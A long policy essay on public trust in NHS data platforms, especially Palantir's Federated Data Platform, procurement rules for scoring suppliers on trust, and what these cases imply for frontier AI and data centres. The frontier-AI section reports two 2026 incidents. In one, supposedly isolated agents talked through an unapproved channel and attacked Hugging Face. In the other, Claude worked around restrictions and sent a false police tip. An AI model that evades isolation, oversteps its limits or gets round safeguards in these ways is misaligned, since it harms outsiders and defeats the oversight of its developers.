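Researchers also observed the jurors' small-group discussions. In *The power and promise of transparency*, Laverty, Jones and colleagues (2024) report that jurors wanted to know the political reasons for collecting more data and which organisations were involved. Jurors had trouble with the government's argument that sharing served the greater good, because it left people little room to voice concerns and made some of them cynical. People can therefore accept data sharing in an emergency and still lose trust. From March 2020 to June 2022, a legal notice set aside the duty of confidentiality for data sharing that supported the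 Covid response. The government introduced the notice with very little public consultation.

Laverty and colleagues also review research that casts doubt on transparency as a remedy. Publishing information can leave people with the work of finding and understanding it but no power to act on it. OpenSAFELY's log is open to this criticism, since few patients will ever read it, but it may still protect them if journalists, campaigners or other researchers read it.

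### Greater Manchester's own platform

NHS Greater Manchester, the care board for about 3.3 million people, runs its own Analytics and Data Science Platform, which links records from GPs, hospitals and social care. Analysts use it to plan services and find groups of patients who need help. NHS Greater Manchester's *Our position on FDP* describes the platform as owned and governed by the board and its partners, and puts its cost at about £2.5 million a year. In one scheme, the board used the data to direct GPs towards patients at high risk, and estimated that this had prevented about 180 heart attacks and 200 strokes in a year.

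In May 2025 the board considered joining the FDP. Matt Hennessey, its chief intelligence and analytics officer, warned that this might be a "time-consuming and possibly retrograde step". Corporate Watch, a research group that campaigns against Palantir, quotes his report. He wrote that the local system had a "hard won foundation of trust", and that the choice of Palantir had caused public concern about data security and the failure to invest in British suppliers. He also said that none of the FDP's products for care boards matched what Greater Manchester already had. The local branch of the union Unite had objected to the FDP, and so had some patients and data controllers.

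In its planning rules of October 2025, NHS England told every care board to join the FDP. Greater Manchester was then the only one that had not signed up, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE planning guidance on FDP ‘at odds’ with existing policy*. The board was due to review its position but put off the decision, and by April 2026 nobody had started on the necessary paper. NHS Greater Manchester's *FOI 2026/1698* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request, explains that public concern had grown since the board's earlier decision and that there was no compelling evidence that the FDP had become better value for the board.

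Palantir's reputation therefore made a difference in at least one public body, though it was not the only reason. At Leeds Teaching Hospitals, a large hospital trust, usefulness seems to explain much of the decision. The trust kept its own tools for outpatients and discharge because it expected to lose functions by switching, but it adopted the FDP's tool for checking waiting lists. A trust that objected to Palantir on principle would probably not have adopted it.

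Tom Bartlett, who led the NHS England team that built the FDP's national products, thinks the comparison with Greater Manchester is unfair. He argues in *MPs heard Manchester is better than FDP. It seems they were misled* that the local platform helps analysts see patterns, while the FDP's hospital tools let staff book an operating theatre or arrange a discharge. In June 2026 Hennessey told MPs that Greater Manchester's technology could match anything the FDP does, though earlier in the same session he had described the local system as built for a care board's needs and different from the tools a hospital trust might need. Bartlett has an interest in defending a system he helped to build, but he concedes that the local platform probably suits Greater Manchester's planners better than the FDP's current products for care boards.

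His strongest point is that every NHS trust in Greater Manchester uses an FDP tool that puts patients waiting for diagnostic tests into a single queue. NHS Greater Manchester's *FOI 2026/1762* (2026) confirms that local trusts work with Palantir on services across the area, although the board has no contract with the company. Board staff help the trusts connect the systems, and NHS Greater Manchester's *FOI 2025/1540* (2026) estimates that this costs £30,000 to £50,000 in staff time a year. A patient in Salford may therefore have data on both platforms, so we can't treat Greater Manchester as an area without Palantir and compare it with the rest of England.

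The local platform also runs on American software, from Microsoft, Tableau and Snowflake, according to Bartlett. NHS Greater Manchester calls it a "UK-delivered platform" in *Your Greater Manchester health and care data questions answered*, and says that governance, data storage and decisions remain under UK control. NHS England says much the same about the FDP. Yet the national campaign hasn't targeted the local platform, which suggests that critics care more about a company's conduct and prominence than its nationality, or that they don't know what software the local platform uses.

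Most of the safeguards are also similar to the FDP's, including audit logs and access limited by job. The clearest difference is that Greater Manchester offers its own opt-out for all purposes beyond direct care. Health Innovation Manchester's *GM ICS Data Sharing Arrangements* (2026) also shows local organisations answering technical questions after a consultation on how they share data.

The evidence that the public trusts the local platform is weak. Hennessey was praising a system he is responsible for, and a report to a board doesn't measure what patients think. Oldham, which is in Greater Manchester, had a high opt-out rate in 2021, so its record doesn't support the idea that the area is unusually trusting.

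### The cases in a grid

The table sorts the clearest cases by whether the public had reason to trust the builder and by how well the arrangement protected patients. Safeguards count as strong if the organisations limited what anyone could do with the records and either removed identifying details or left the records where they were.

| | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted builder** | care.data: closed before the national collection began | OpenSAFELY: 87% of jurors wanted it to continue. Greater Manchester's platform: still running, with no national campaign against it |
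| **Distrusted builder** | Streams at the Royal Free: a regulator's ruling and a long public dispute | DeepMind at Moorfields: little protest |

The FDP had a distrusted builder, and its safeguards are hard to classify as strong or weak. They were strong on paper, but NHS England described a restriction on suppliers' access that did not exist. The Data Store is also hard to place, because jurors supported it less than OpenSAFELY but did not reject it.

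The only clear case of a distrusted builder with strong safeguards is one research project at one hospital. There is no such case among national systems, which are what the argument over Palantir is about. There is also no case of a project with weak safeguards that people accepted once they understood it. The old releases of hospital records went on for years, but hardly anyone knew about them.

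Within each row, better safeguards went with better reactions, whoever the builder was. Comparisons between rows are less informative. care.data and Streams both failed, so trust in the NHS did not make up for weak safeguards. OpenSAFELY and Moorfields both did well, but we can't say which people accepted more readily, because jurors voted on OpenSAFELY while the public barely noticed Moorfields.

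Other differences could account for much of the pattern. Research on eye disease and Covid has an obvious purpose, while care.data's aims included economic growth. The emergency probably helped OpenSAFELY at the start, but it can't explain why jurors preferred OpenSAFELY to the Data Store. Scale matters less than it might seem, since OpenSAFELY covers most of England and Moorfields involved a single hospital. Identifiability is harder to separate from the safeguards, because removing names is itself a safeguard and may even have been the most important one.

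Publicity affects how people judge both the builder and the safeguards. Understanding Patient Data observes that arguments about Palantir tend to merge separate questions about the software, the governance, the company's values and reliance on American technology. Publicity also brought the FDP closer scrutiny than Greater Manchester's platform has had, so some projects may appear to have strong safeguards simply because fewer people have looked for mistakes.

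These cases suggest that the public can accept a project from a distrusted builder and reject one from a trusted builder. They can't show how much better the safeguards would have to be to make up for a builder as unpopular as Palantir, or whether any safeguards would be enough for a national system. A better test may come after 2029, if a different company wins the next NHS contract and runs the platform under the same rules. Researchers could then compare complaints and opt-outs before and after the change, although the disruption of moving hospitals to new software would also affect those figures.

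## Should a supplier's reputation count when a public contract is awarded?

The government will start looking for the next Federated Data Platform contractor in the second half of 2027 and will have to choose its scoring criteria. In 2023 NHS England assessed six things, none of which was whether patients or staff would trust the winner. Evidence that people distrust a supplier doesn't settle whether a buyer should act on that distrust, because people can reject a company for bad reasons as well as good ones.

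In October 2025 an MP asked whether the government's assessment of alternatives to Palantir had considered patient trust. The health minister Zubir Ahmed replied that bidders had to show financial, commercial, security and technical capability, according to Parallel Parliament. He also described the platform's privacy controls but did not say that anyone had assessed trust.

NHS England thought it had a good reason not to count a supplier's reputation. When campaigners sent NHS trusts identical letters about Palantir, it drafted a reply for the trusts to use, which SECAmb (2025), the ambulance trust for part of south-east England, later released. The reply says that NHS England must treat all bidders equally, regardless of what the public thinks of the company or what views its shareholders hold, and cannot exclude a company that is lawfully established and able to bid.

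### Reasons to count it

A data platform is only worth its price if people use it. If staff avoid it or patients withdraw their records because of the company that built it, the NHS gets less for its money, even if the company has done nothing wrong. Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, made a similar point before the competition began. Locking health data away would make it worthless, Byrne wrote in *In pursuit of balance* (2022), but using it in ways that damaged patients' trust would be "counterproductive".

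The measured harm is fairly small, since the opt-outs of 2026 were too few to spoil most research. Hospitals' reluctance to use the software probably does more harm, because NHS England pays for the licences whether or not they use it, but nobody has worked out how much of that reluctance was about Palantir.

A company's past is also evidence of how it will behave when nobody can watch it. According to NHS England, the contract forbids Palantir to market NHS data, even in anonymised form, or to train an AI model on it. Patients cannot check that Palantir complies, so they depend on NHS England to notice a breach and tell them. But in 2026 NHS England had to correct its own account of who could see identifiable records.

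This argument covers only the relevant parts of a company's past. If a bidder had leaked an earlier customer's files, any hospital would want to know. Palantir's work for US immigration enforcement shows which customers it will accept, but gives little evidence of whether it follows their instructions. Critics could reply that a company comfortable with that work might not object if a future government wanted health records for the same purpose. That concern is fair, though it is partly about the government.

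Patients also can't switch to a different data platform or opt out of this one, whereas someone who dislikes a bank can move their money. The award is therefore one of the few points at which patients' views could affect who handles their records. David Nicholl of the Doctors' Association UK said in November 2026 that the interests of patients and health professionals should determine the next contract. Few people think patients should choose who makes the hospital's scanners, but their records contain things they told their doctors in confidence, and a supplier's engineers may be able to read them.

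### Reasons to ignore it

Reputation depends heavily on publicity, and Amazon's part in the FDP has had far less of it than Palantir's. Journalists investigate famous companies more often than obscure ones, so a little-known bidder with a worse history could easily have a better reputation. Scoring bidders on public trust would also give them a reason to spend money on advertising instead of security, and to spread unflattering stories about their rivals.

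Equal treatment matters because officials can misuse a vague criterion. An assessor who wants a friend's company to win could mark the other bidder down for "trust", and the mark would be very hard to prove wrong. Byrne saw the need for both fairness and judgement. In 2022 she advised NHS England to consider how bidders' track records and values fitted those of the NHS. In 2023, according to the trade magazine HSJ, she asked it to show that it had safeguards to "ensure the competition is fair".

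Later governments would also inherit the power to mark companies down for their reputation. One minister might use it against a company whose founder doubts that freedom and democracy are compatible, and the next might use it against a company founded by one of their own critics.

Some ministers would rather judge a supplier by its work. In the House of Lords in March 2026, Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, said that more than 50,000 patients had asked their local trusts to keep their data off the platform, and asked whether the association with Palantir was damaging the NHS. The health minister, Baroness Merron, answered, "I would first look at delivery" (Parallel Parliament). On this view, Palantir may process data only on the NHS's instructions, so its leaders' opinions don't affect patients' records unless the company breaks its contract.

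That works well when performance is easy to measure, as when a system keeps crashing. Confidentiality is harder to measure, because a breach may stay hidden for years. The buyer also has to choose a supplier before the work begins, so it can judge a company it hasn't used before only by its record with other customers.

### What O'Neill's argument changes

Onora O'Neill thinks that trying to increase trust is a mistake. Bernard Madoff's investors would have been better off with less of it. She argues that people should trust those who deserve it and not those who don't, and that they need usable evidence to tell the difference. She suggests asking whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular task. For example, you might trust a teacher to teach your child to read but not to drive the school minibus.

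A score based on an opinion poll would fail this test. It would have favoured Madoff before his fraud was exposed, and it could make a well-run company lose a contract because of a false rumour.

But NHS England's reply to the campaigners isn't fully convincing either. It is a good argument against scoring public perception, but a buyer can ignore perception and still look closely at trustworthiness. The six elements that NHS England tested covered competence fairly well, and information governance and data security covered part of reliability, but none of the six was specifically about honesty. A buyer could ask, for instance, how quickly a bidder had told previous customers about its mistakes, and check the answer with those customers.

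O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it has made itself vulnerable to her by taking them back without asking questions. A platform supplier could do something similar by publishing a log of every time its staff opened identifiable records, admitting independent inspectors without notice, and agreeing to lose the contract without compensation after a serious breach. These promises would be much riskier for a careless company than for a careful one, so a bidder's willingness to make them would give the buyer evidence that a brochure wouldn't.

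Her test does not address every objection to Palantir. Some people don't want the NHS to pay the company at all because of its work for the Israeli military, and evidence about data handling cannot answer their objection. It would be odd to ask procurement assessors to score it. If the NHS is to refuse a company on moral grounds, ministers should make the decision openly, under a rule that applies to every company, and defend it in Parliament.

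The practical effects of unfair distrust are harder to deal with. If a false rumour led half of all hospitals to refuse a sound system, the NHS would still lose its benefits in those hospitals. A buyer could reasonably treat this as a risk to delivery and ask each bidder how it would manage it. But the reasons for the distrust matter as well as its effects. If patients distrusted a company because of its owners' religion, the NHS would be wrong to mark down its bid, however many hospitals refused to use its software.

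### What the Procurement Act lets a buyer weigh

The 2023 award came under the Public Contracts Regulations 2015. The main parts of the Procurement Act 2023 came into force on 24 February 2025, so they should cover the new competition. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the 2015 regulations still govern any procurement that began before that date.

The Act requires public buyers to have regard to value for money, public benefit, and acting with integrity and being seen to do so. Buyers must also treat suppliers the same unless a difference between them justifies different treatment. An official who wants to take trust into account can find some support in the words "public benefit", but those words do not override the more detailed rules on rejecting and scoring bids.

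The Act sets out grounds on which a buyer can reject a company outright. Schedule 6 lists the mandatory grounds, which include convictions for bribery and fraud. Schedule 7 lists the discretionary ones, which include serious breaches of earlier public contracts, professional misconduct that calls a company's integrity into question, and threats to national security. In both cases the buyer has to consider whether the problem is continuing or likely to happen again, and the company can show that it has reformed.

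The table applies these rules to the sorts of objection that people make to suppliers.

| Objection to a bidder | What the buyer can probably do |
|---|---|
| A conviction for bribery | Must exclude the company, unless the problem is unlikely to recur |
| A serious breach of an earlier public contract | May exclude it, if the problem is likely to recur |
| A threat to national security | May exclude it |
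| Lawful work for a foreign army or immigration agency | Nothing, unless the work involved misconduct |
| The founders' political opinions | Nothing |
| A poor showing in opinion polls | Nothing |
| Weak plans for telling patients who can see their data | Give it a lower score, if a published criterion covers this |

NHS England was therefore broadly right that it could not exclude Palantir for being unpopular, but this does not settle whether it could have given marks for trust.

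Under the Act, a scoring criterion must relate to the subject matter of the contract, be clear, measurable and specific, and be proportionate to the contract's complexity and cost. A criterion based on how much the public trusts a company would probably fail. It measures feelings about the company more than the service on offer, and assessors would learn almost nothing from a poll about the smaller firms that might bid, because most people have never heard of them.

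A buyer could instead score what each bidder promises to do to deserve trust, such as how few engineers would need to see identifiable records, who would audit them, and what the bidder would publish. These questions concern how the company will supply the service, which the Act allows criteria to cover. They would also be compatible with equal treatment, because every bidder would answer the same questions and know the available marks in advance. A losing bidder could still challenge such a criterion, and a judge might read the Act more strictly.

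Nationality is easier to settle. The Act lets a buyer disregard bids from companies outside the UK and the countries it has procurement treaties with. This power is unlikely to be much use against an American company, because the United States and the UK both belong to the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement. In any case, the lead bidder in 2023 was Palantir's British subsidiary.

Ministers had more freedom when they decided whether to extend the existing contract, because they were not comparing bidders and the NHS could extend it but did not have to. NHS England had said the review would cover uptake, product development, benefits, strategy and the market for alternative suppliers. Trust was not on that list either, although it could influence the decision by affecting uptake.

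### The National Data Guardian's letter

Byrne returned to the question in October 2026, about five weeks before the government announced that decision. The National Data Guardian's office published her letter to the health minister, James Frith, with a summary on 12 October. According to the summary, she advised him to give public and professional trust "substantial weight" when evaluating suppliers of systems that involve health and care data.

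This was firmer than her 2022 advice to NHS England to be mindful of suppliers' records and values. It also included professional trust, meaning the confidence of the doctors, nurses and analysts who have to use the system and explain it to patients.

Byrne also wanted clear, objective evidence of the platform's benefits and limitations, in a culture open to challenge. She asked the government to address vendor lock-in, data sovereignty and the difficulty of connecting different systems, and to consider open standards and open-source technology. The summary says that she does not recommend a particular contractual outcome, so neither side can fairly claim her support for keeping or removing Palantir.

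She stayed within her role as an adviser by leaving the outcome open. This also fits O'Neill's argument better than recommending that Palantir be dropped, since a buyer that gives weight to trust still has to look at the evidence about each company. But "substantial weight" could mean scoring bidders on their popularity, scoring them on their plans for openness, or only asking assessors to discuss trust before they choose. The summary does not specify which, and the Act treats these very differently.

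Frith's plans for the new tender match much of Byrne's advice on lock-in, but Stan does not mention a weight for trust when describing them.

### Two invented bids

Suppose two companies bid the same price to run the platform. Company A has slightly better software, but more people trust company B.

| Marks out of 100 | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Technical quality | 85 | 80 |
| Price | 80 | 80 |
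| Trust, from an opinion poll | 40 | 80 |
| Trustworthiness, from evidence | 70 | 75 |

The marks for trustworthiness come from references, past audits and the promises each company will write into the contract. Company A does much better here than in the poll, perhaps because its founder is controversial but its record is clean and it has agreed to publish its access logs.

If the buyer ignores trust and weights technical quality at 70% and price at 30%, company A's total is 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 80 = 83.5 and company B's is 80. The next table shows the totals when the buyer shifts some of the weight from technical quality to trust.

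| How the buyer scores the bids | Company A | Company B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trust criterion | 83.5 | 80 | A |
| Poll, worth 5% | 81.25 | 80 | A |
| Poll, worth 10% | 79 | 80 | B |
| Evidence, worth 10% | 82 | 79.5 | A |

With the poll, company B overtakes company A once trust is worth just under 8% of the marks. Even a criterion with a small weight can decide a close competition, and an official who knew the likely scores could choose a weight to favour a preferred bidder. The buyer should therefore fix and publish the weights before it opens any bids.

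If trustworthiness were scored on evidence instead of the poll and given a 10% weight, company A would still win, because company B's lead on trustworthiness is too small to make up for its weaker software. If company A had refused inspections and hidden a breach from an earlier customer, it might have scored 20 for trustworthiness instead of 70. Its total would then fall to 77, and company B would win. That seems the right result, and it doesn't depend on whether people like the company's founder.

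Assessors might still disagree about how serious an old breach was, and large companies have more lawyers to help them describe their records favourably. But under the Act the buyer has to explain its scores to the companies it assessed. If it tells company A that it lost marks for refusing inspections, company A can change its policy before the next competition, whereas a poor poll result would give it little to act on.

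## Does the lesson from health records carry over to frontier AI?

The most capable AI models, known as frontier models, run in data centres full of specialised chips. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train a model there by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it gives useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, but most customers never get a copy. They send requests to a data centre, where the developer or a hosting company runs the model for them. A hospital or council that buys AI this way depends on the model, the company that built it and the company that hosts it.

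Frontier AI affects more people than a patient-record platform does. According to DSIT, 56% of UK adults had used AI that writes human-like text in the previous three months. AI also affects people whose employer or council uses it, people who live beside a data centre, and anyone harmed when a model does something its developer did not intend.

### Nobody can fully opt out

Patients cannot opt out of the FDP, but they can at least limit other uses of their records. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) separates AI that people choose to use from AI that affects them through other people's decisions, such as who gets a job interview or a benefit payment. People who delete a chatbot from their phones still can't stop an employer using one to sort their applications.

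People judge AI partly by what it is used for, as they do with health data. Modhvadia's *How do people feel about AI?* reports a UK survey of 3,513 people in which 86% saw benefits in using AI to detect cancer risk. But 59% were concerned about AI deciding who is eligible for welfare, up from 44% in 2022/23.

The closest equivalent to an opt-out is a local vote against a data centre. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) counts 603 local restrictions in 445 American counties by October 2026, 534 of them from that year. In the November elections, voters chose the restrictive side on all 42 data-centre questions Miklian identified. *Buckle Up! The Great Data-Centre Revolt Is Coming to the UK* (Buller, 2026) counts 41 ballots and one exception.

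Even a successful vote gives a town limited protection. Miklian found that projects were about 8 percentage points less likely to have started construction in counties that restricted data centres within six months of the announcement, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The developer can also build elsewhere, and the residents' employers can still use the model.

### Harm to outsiders, and safeguards they can't check

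Misuse of a patient-record platform mainly harms the patients whose records it holds, but an AI system can harm people who have no connection with it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation group METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

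NHS England's mistake over suppliers' access to the FDP was mainly in how it described a safeguard, whereas OpenAI's safeguard failed. It is also harder to know in advance whether a safeguard on an AI model will work. An auditor can check who has permission to open a set of records and compare the list with what the public was told, but auditing an AI model requires predicting what it will do in situations nobody has tested, and the agents at OpenAI found an unapproved way to communicate.

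Few organisations can build frontier AI systems. Greater Manchester runs its own health-data platform for about £2.5 million a year. By contrast, the largest American technology companies have set aside a record $725 billion for capital spending in 2026, most of it for data centres, according to Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*. Equinix, an American company, plans to spend £3.9 billion on one campus at Potters Bar, north of London, nearly 12 times the maximum value of the FDP contract. A public body that distrusts every bidder for a data platform might build its own, but few could build their own frontier model.

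The lesson from Moorfields, where people accepted a distrusted builder under better terms, is harder to apply to frontier AI. Moorfields could remove patients' names before it sent DeepMind any scans, but no equally simple step makes a frontier model safe for people who are not party to the contract.

### What the two cases have in common

Dependence on a supplier works in much the same way. Ministers kept Palantir until 2029 partly because removing it would have disrupted hospitals. A council that redesigns its services around one company's model could face the same problem, although a model may be easier to replace than a data platform if several companies sell similar models. Amazon, whose machines run the FDP, is also one of the largest builders of AI data centres.

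Purposes can also change after the public has had its say. The Royal Free's agreement with DeepMind allowed much more than kidney alerts. At Potters Bar, a joint venture including a local property developer applied for planning permission for a data centre in September 2024 and got it in January 2025. Equinix bought the site nine months later. Residents in *Responsible Data-Centre Siting* (Peeroo and Wolf, 2026), a study of the proposal, said they could not judge its value without knowing who would use it. One interviewee objected that maintaining patient records and running a chatbot for fun counted as equally useful. A model is even less tied to a purpose than a building, because the same weights can summarise a medical letter or help someone write an advertisement.

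The third similarity is secrecy. American developers often negotiate over land, power and tax breaks in private before residents hear about a project. Miklian found that in 60% of counties with at least three news outlets, local or regional journalists had covered a project by the month it first appeared in his records. In counties with fewer outlets, the figure was 40%. Reporters gave the date of a coming hearing or vote in only 15 counties, with a median of 12 days' notice. The Royal Free's patients also had to rely on a journalist for information.

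Some advice to the industry could make this worse. The communications consultancy SEC Newgate (2026) found that the UK public cannot separate data centres from their feelings about AI. It recommends caution about linking new data centres to AI and suggests highlighting the other digital services they support. Following this advice for a data centre built mainly for AI would repeat the mistake of the care.data leaflet, which left out the risks.

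### Whom people trust with AI

Most Americans have little confidence in either the companies that build AI or the government that might regulate them. The Next Web (2026) reports that in the February 2026 survey behind Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in the US government to regulate it effectively.

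Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, according to the news site Tokenfeed. An AI company has little reason to exaggerate public distrust of AI companies, though one that presents itself as cautious may not mind reporting it.

Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes annual AI statistics, reports that 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure in any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and in Singapore it was 81%. Putting a government in charge of AI might therefore reassure people in one country and worry them in another.

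DSIT surveyed 30,698 people in Britain from November 2025 to March 2026, asking how much they trusted organisations to keep personal data safe.

| Organisation | A great deal or a fair amount of trust |
|---|---|
| Banks and other financial institutions | 75% |
| NHS | 73% |
| Government departments | 60% |
| Big technology companies | 35% |
| High street retailers and supermarkets | 27% |
| Social media companies | 18% |

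The low score for big technology companies fits the 2024 conjoint experiment, in which they did worst as recipients of data. But banks, which are mostly private companies, scored as well as the NHS. People may trust banks because regulators supervise them closely, or because most adults use one for years without a serious problem. The question was about data, and people might answer differently about building AI.

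Universities score well on honesty. In the same survey, 75% trusted university scientists to give accurate information about science and technology, compared with 38% for ministers and MPs. Echo Group cites a 2025 poll by the Cicero Institute, an American think tank, in which 38% chose scientists and researchers as the group they most trusted to develop AI and 6% chose the government. People who trust scientists to tell the truth may not have considered whether a university could run a data centre.

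Echo Group, a less established source than Pew, also asked who should have the most say in AI development. Independent scientists got 29%, technology companies 24%, government regulators 24% and "other" 24%. International bodies were not a separate option, so these figures can't show how many people would prefer one.

Most people know too little about individual AI companies to prefer one over another. In May 2026, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked Americans whether they had strong feelings about any of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Palantir. Most had little to say, and those with opinions talked about ethical conduct, privacy, surveillance and whether a company put profit before the public good.

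A Blue Rose Research poll of 4,655 Americans, published by the campaign group Climate Power (2026), found a similar pattern. In the poll, 78% had a favourable opinion of Google and 76% of Amazon. For OpenAI, 29% were favourable and 36% unfavourable. Most respondents (79%) had not heard enough about Anthropic to say, while 8% were favourable and 13% unfavourable. Opinions of OpenAI have also become more partisan. Axios (2026) reports that the company's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

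In the argument over Palantir, critics knew the company's customers and founders well. By contrast, an unfamiliar AI developer might meet less opposition at first, but it would have little goodwill to draw on after a mistake.

### Is it the company, the building or the AI?

People get to vote on data centres more often than on any other part of frontier AI, so opposition to them is useful evidence about what people object to. That opposition has grown quickly. In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*.

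British opposition is also substantial. Ipsos' *Over half of Britons oppose new data centres in their local area* (2026) reports a November poll in which 53% would oppose a local data centre and 16% would support one. Earlier in the year, a YouGov poll for Cavendish Consulting found 56% in favour. The polls came from different companies and may have asked the question differently, so the change in opinion was probably smaller than the gap between these figures.

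Masley, a blogger who worries about AI safety, argues that if people mainly objected to the companies, they would also object to the companies' other buildings. He points out that Amazon's warehouses are popular and that few Americans strongly disapprove of Google (5%), Microsoft (7%) or Amazon (8%), although 22% strongly disapprove of Meta. He thinks most opponents mean what they say about water, electricity and their neighbourhoods. He admits that this conclusion suits him and that he could be wrong.

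Gallup's interviews support him. When it asked opponents for their reasons in their own words, half mentioned data centres' use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. By Masley's reading, at least three-quarters did not mention AI. Amazon is one of the best-liked companies in the country, but according to Caltech it gave up a data-centre project in Tucson because of local concern about cooling water.

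Other evidence suggests that AI matters more than these answers imply. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports an August poll in which the research company Public First asked 2,007 Americans about building more of several types of facilities in the country.

| What America would build | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres for online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 42% | 24% |
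| Data centres for storing government data | 37% | 26% |
| Office space for a new AI laboratory | 34% | 29% |
| Data centres for training AI models | 31% | 33% |

Support for data centres falls by 11 points when their purpose changes from banking and streaming to training AI. Part of the fall may come from a belief that AI data centres use more power and water, but that belief can't explain the modest support for the AI laboratory, which would only be an office.

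The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, describes a randomised experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The institute concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but judge the whole AI industry when they consider a data centre. An earlier Harvard and MIT poll of 1,000 Americans, described by the Salata Institute, reached the opposite conclusion, that people judge data centres like any other big industrial project. The poll was in November 2025, when more people supported a local data centre than opposed one, so people's reasons may have changed as opposition grew.

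Another survey gives reason to doubt that AI caused that growth. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) found that opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer 2026, while expectations about AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Heavy users of AI were less pessimistic about the technology than people who never used it, but almost as likely to oppose a data centre nearby (60% against 64%).

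These findings can fit together. Worries about bills, water and the neighbourhood seem to have driven the recent rise, and dislike of AI makes people less willing to put up with these problems. A town might tolerate a noisy building that stores hospital records but reject an identical one that trains chatbots. Bove reports a Milltown Partners survey of 6,872 American voters in which 67% cited rising energy bills as a reason to oppose data centres, and 59% objected that companies, not people like them, would receive the gains from AI. The second complaint would apply to almost any private developer.

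None of these studies randomly varied which company people were told was behind the same data centre, so they can't rule out that the company affects people's views. In focus groups by the think tank Third Way, most participants were unpersuaded by a speech on the benefits of data centres by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether or not they knew who he was. That suggests they were judging the argument more than the speaker.

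In Peeroo and Wolf's survey of 204 Potters Bar residents, 62% opposed the data centre and 8% supported it. With a sample that small, each figure could be off by several points, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Of those with concerns, 65% named the loss of protected countryside and wildlife among their top three, ahead of traffic (45%), energy (35%) and water (33%). Four in five felt that developers and decision-makers gave their views little or no consideration. One interviewee complained that local people didn't really know which company they were inviting in, an objection to the lack of openness more than to Equinix itself.

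*Homes first, data centres last* (Palstra, 2026) reports a YouGov poll for the campaign group People vs Big Tech in the UK and six other European countries. Large majorities wanted communities to have a vote on whether a data centre is built in their area.

### Did the incidents of 2026 change anyone's mind?

The break-in at Hugging Face made a developer's internal testing a public issue. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". On 16 November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

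Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

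Both companies now have a record that a public buyer could examine. A buyer would learn from the failures and from how quickly each company noticed them and told the people affected.

The polls don't show whether the incidents reduced trust. Annenberg finished its survey on 19 July, before most people could have heard of the break-in. Just Capital (2026) polled 1,000 Americans about AI companies on 18 August, but a single poll can't show by itself how opinion changed in July. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, became less positive about AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes, but its summary does not link the change to any event.

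The longer trend doesn't settle the matter either. *The Centre Cannot Hold* (ThinkLabour, Weir and Cridland, 2026) cites a Pew survey from June in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Masley notes that the figure has barely moved since around ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so most of the increase came long before the break-in. In an NBC exit poll after the November elections, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the question combined AI with data centres, someone angry about an electricity bill could have given the same answer as someone alarmed by the agents.

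Frontier AI has no opt-out register, so nobody can compare what people tell pollsters with what they do, as researchers could with health records. The closest substitute is local votes on data centres, but those don't measure trust in any particular developer.

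## Who should build and host frontier AI infrastructure?

Residents who vote against a data centre have no say over whose model runs in one that gets built, but public bodies make that choice when they buy AI, and governments make it when they decide what to fund. They have roughly six options. They can rely on a leading AI company that runs its own models, a foreign cloud company that promises to keep data in the country, or a domestic firm. They can also use publicly owned computers, run a downloadable model themselves, or build something jointly with other countries.

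The health cases suggest five questions to ask about each option. Can outsiders check what the organisation says about itself, as the National Data Guardian could not when NHS England explained the engineers' access? Could a buyer replace it more easily than the NHS can replace Palantir? What happens to its promises if another organisation takes over, as Google did with Streams? Does it have other uses for the data? Can the people affected object? With frontier AI, it is also urgent to ask who can switch the system off or force its operator to hand over what it holds. Two events in 2026 bear on these questions.

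### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that find and fix software security flaws.

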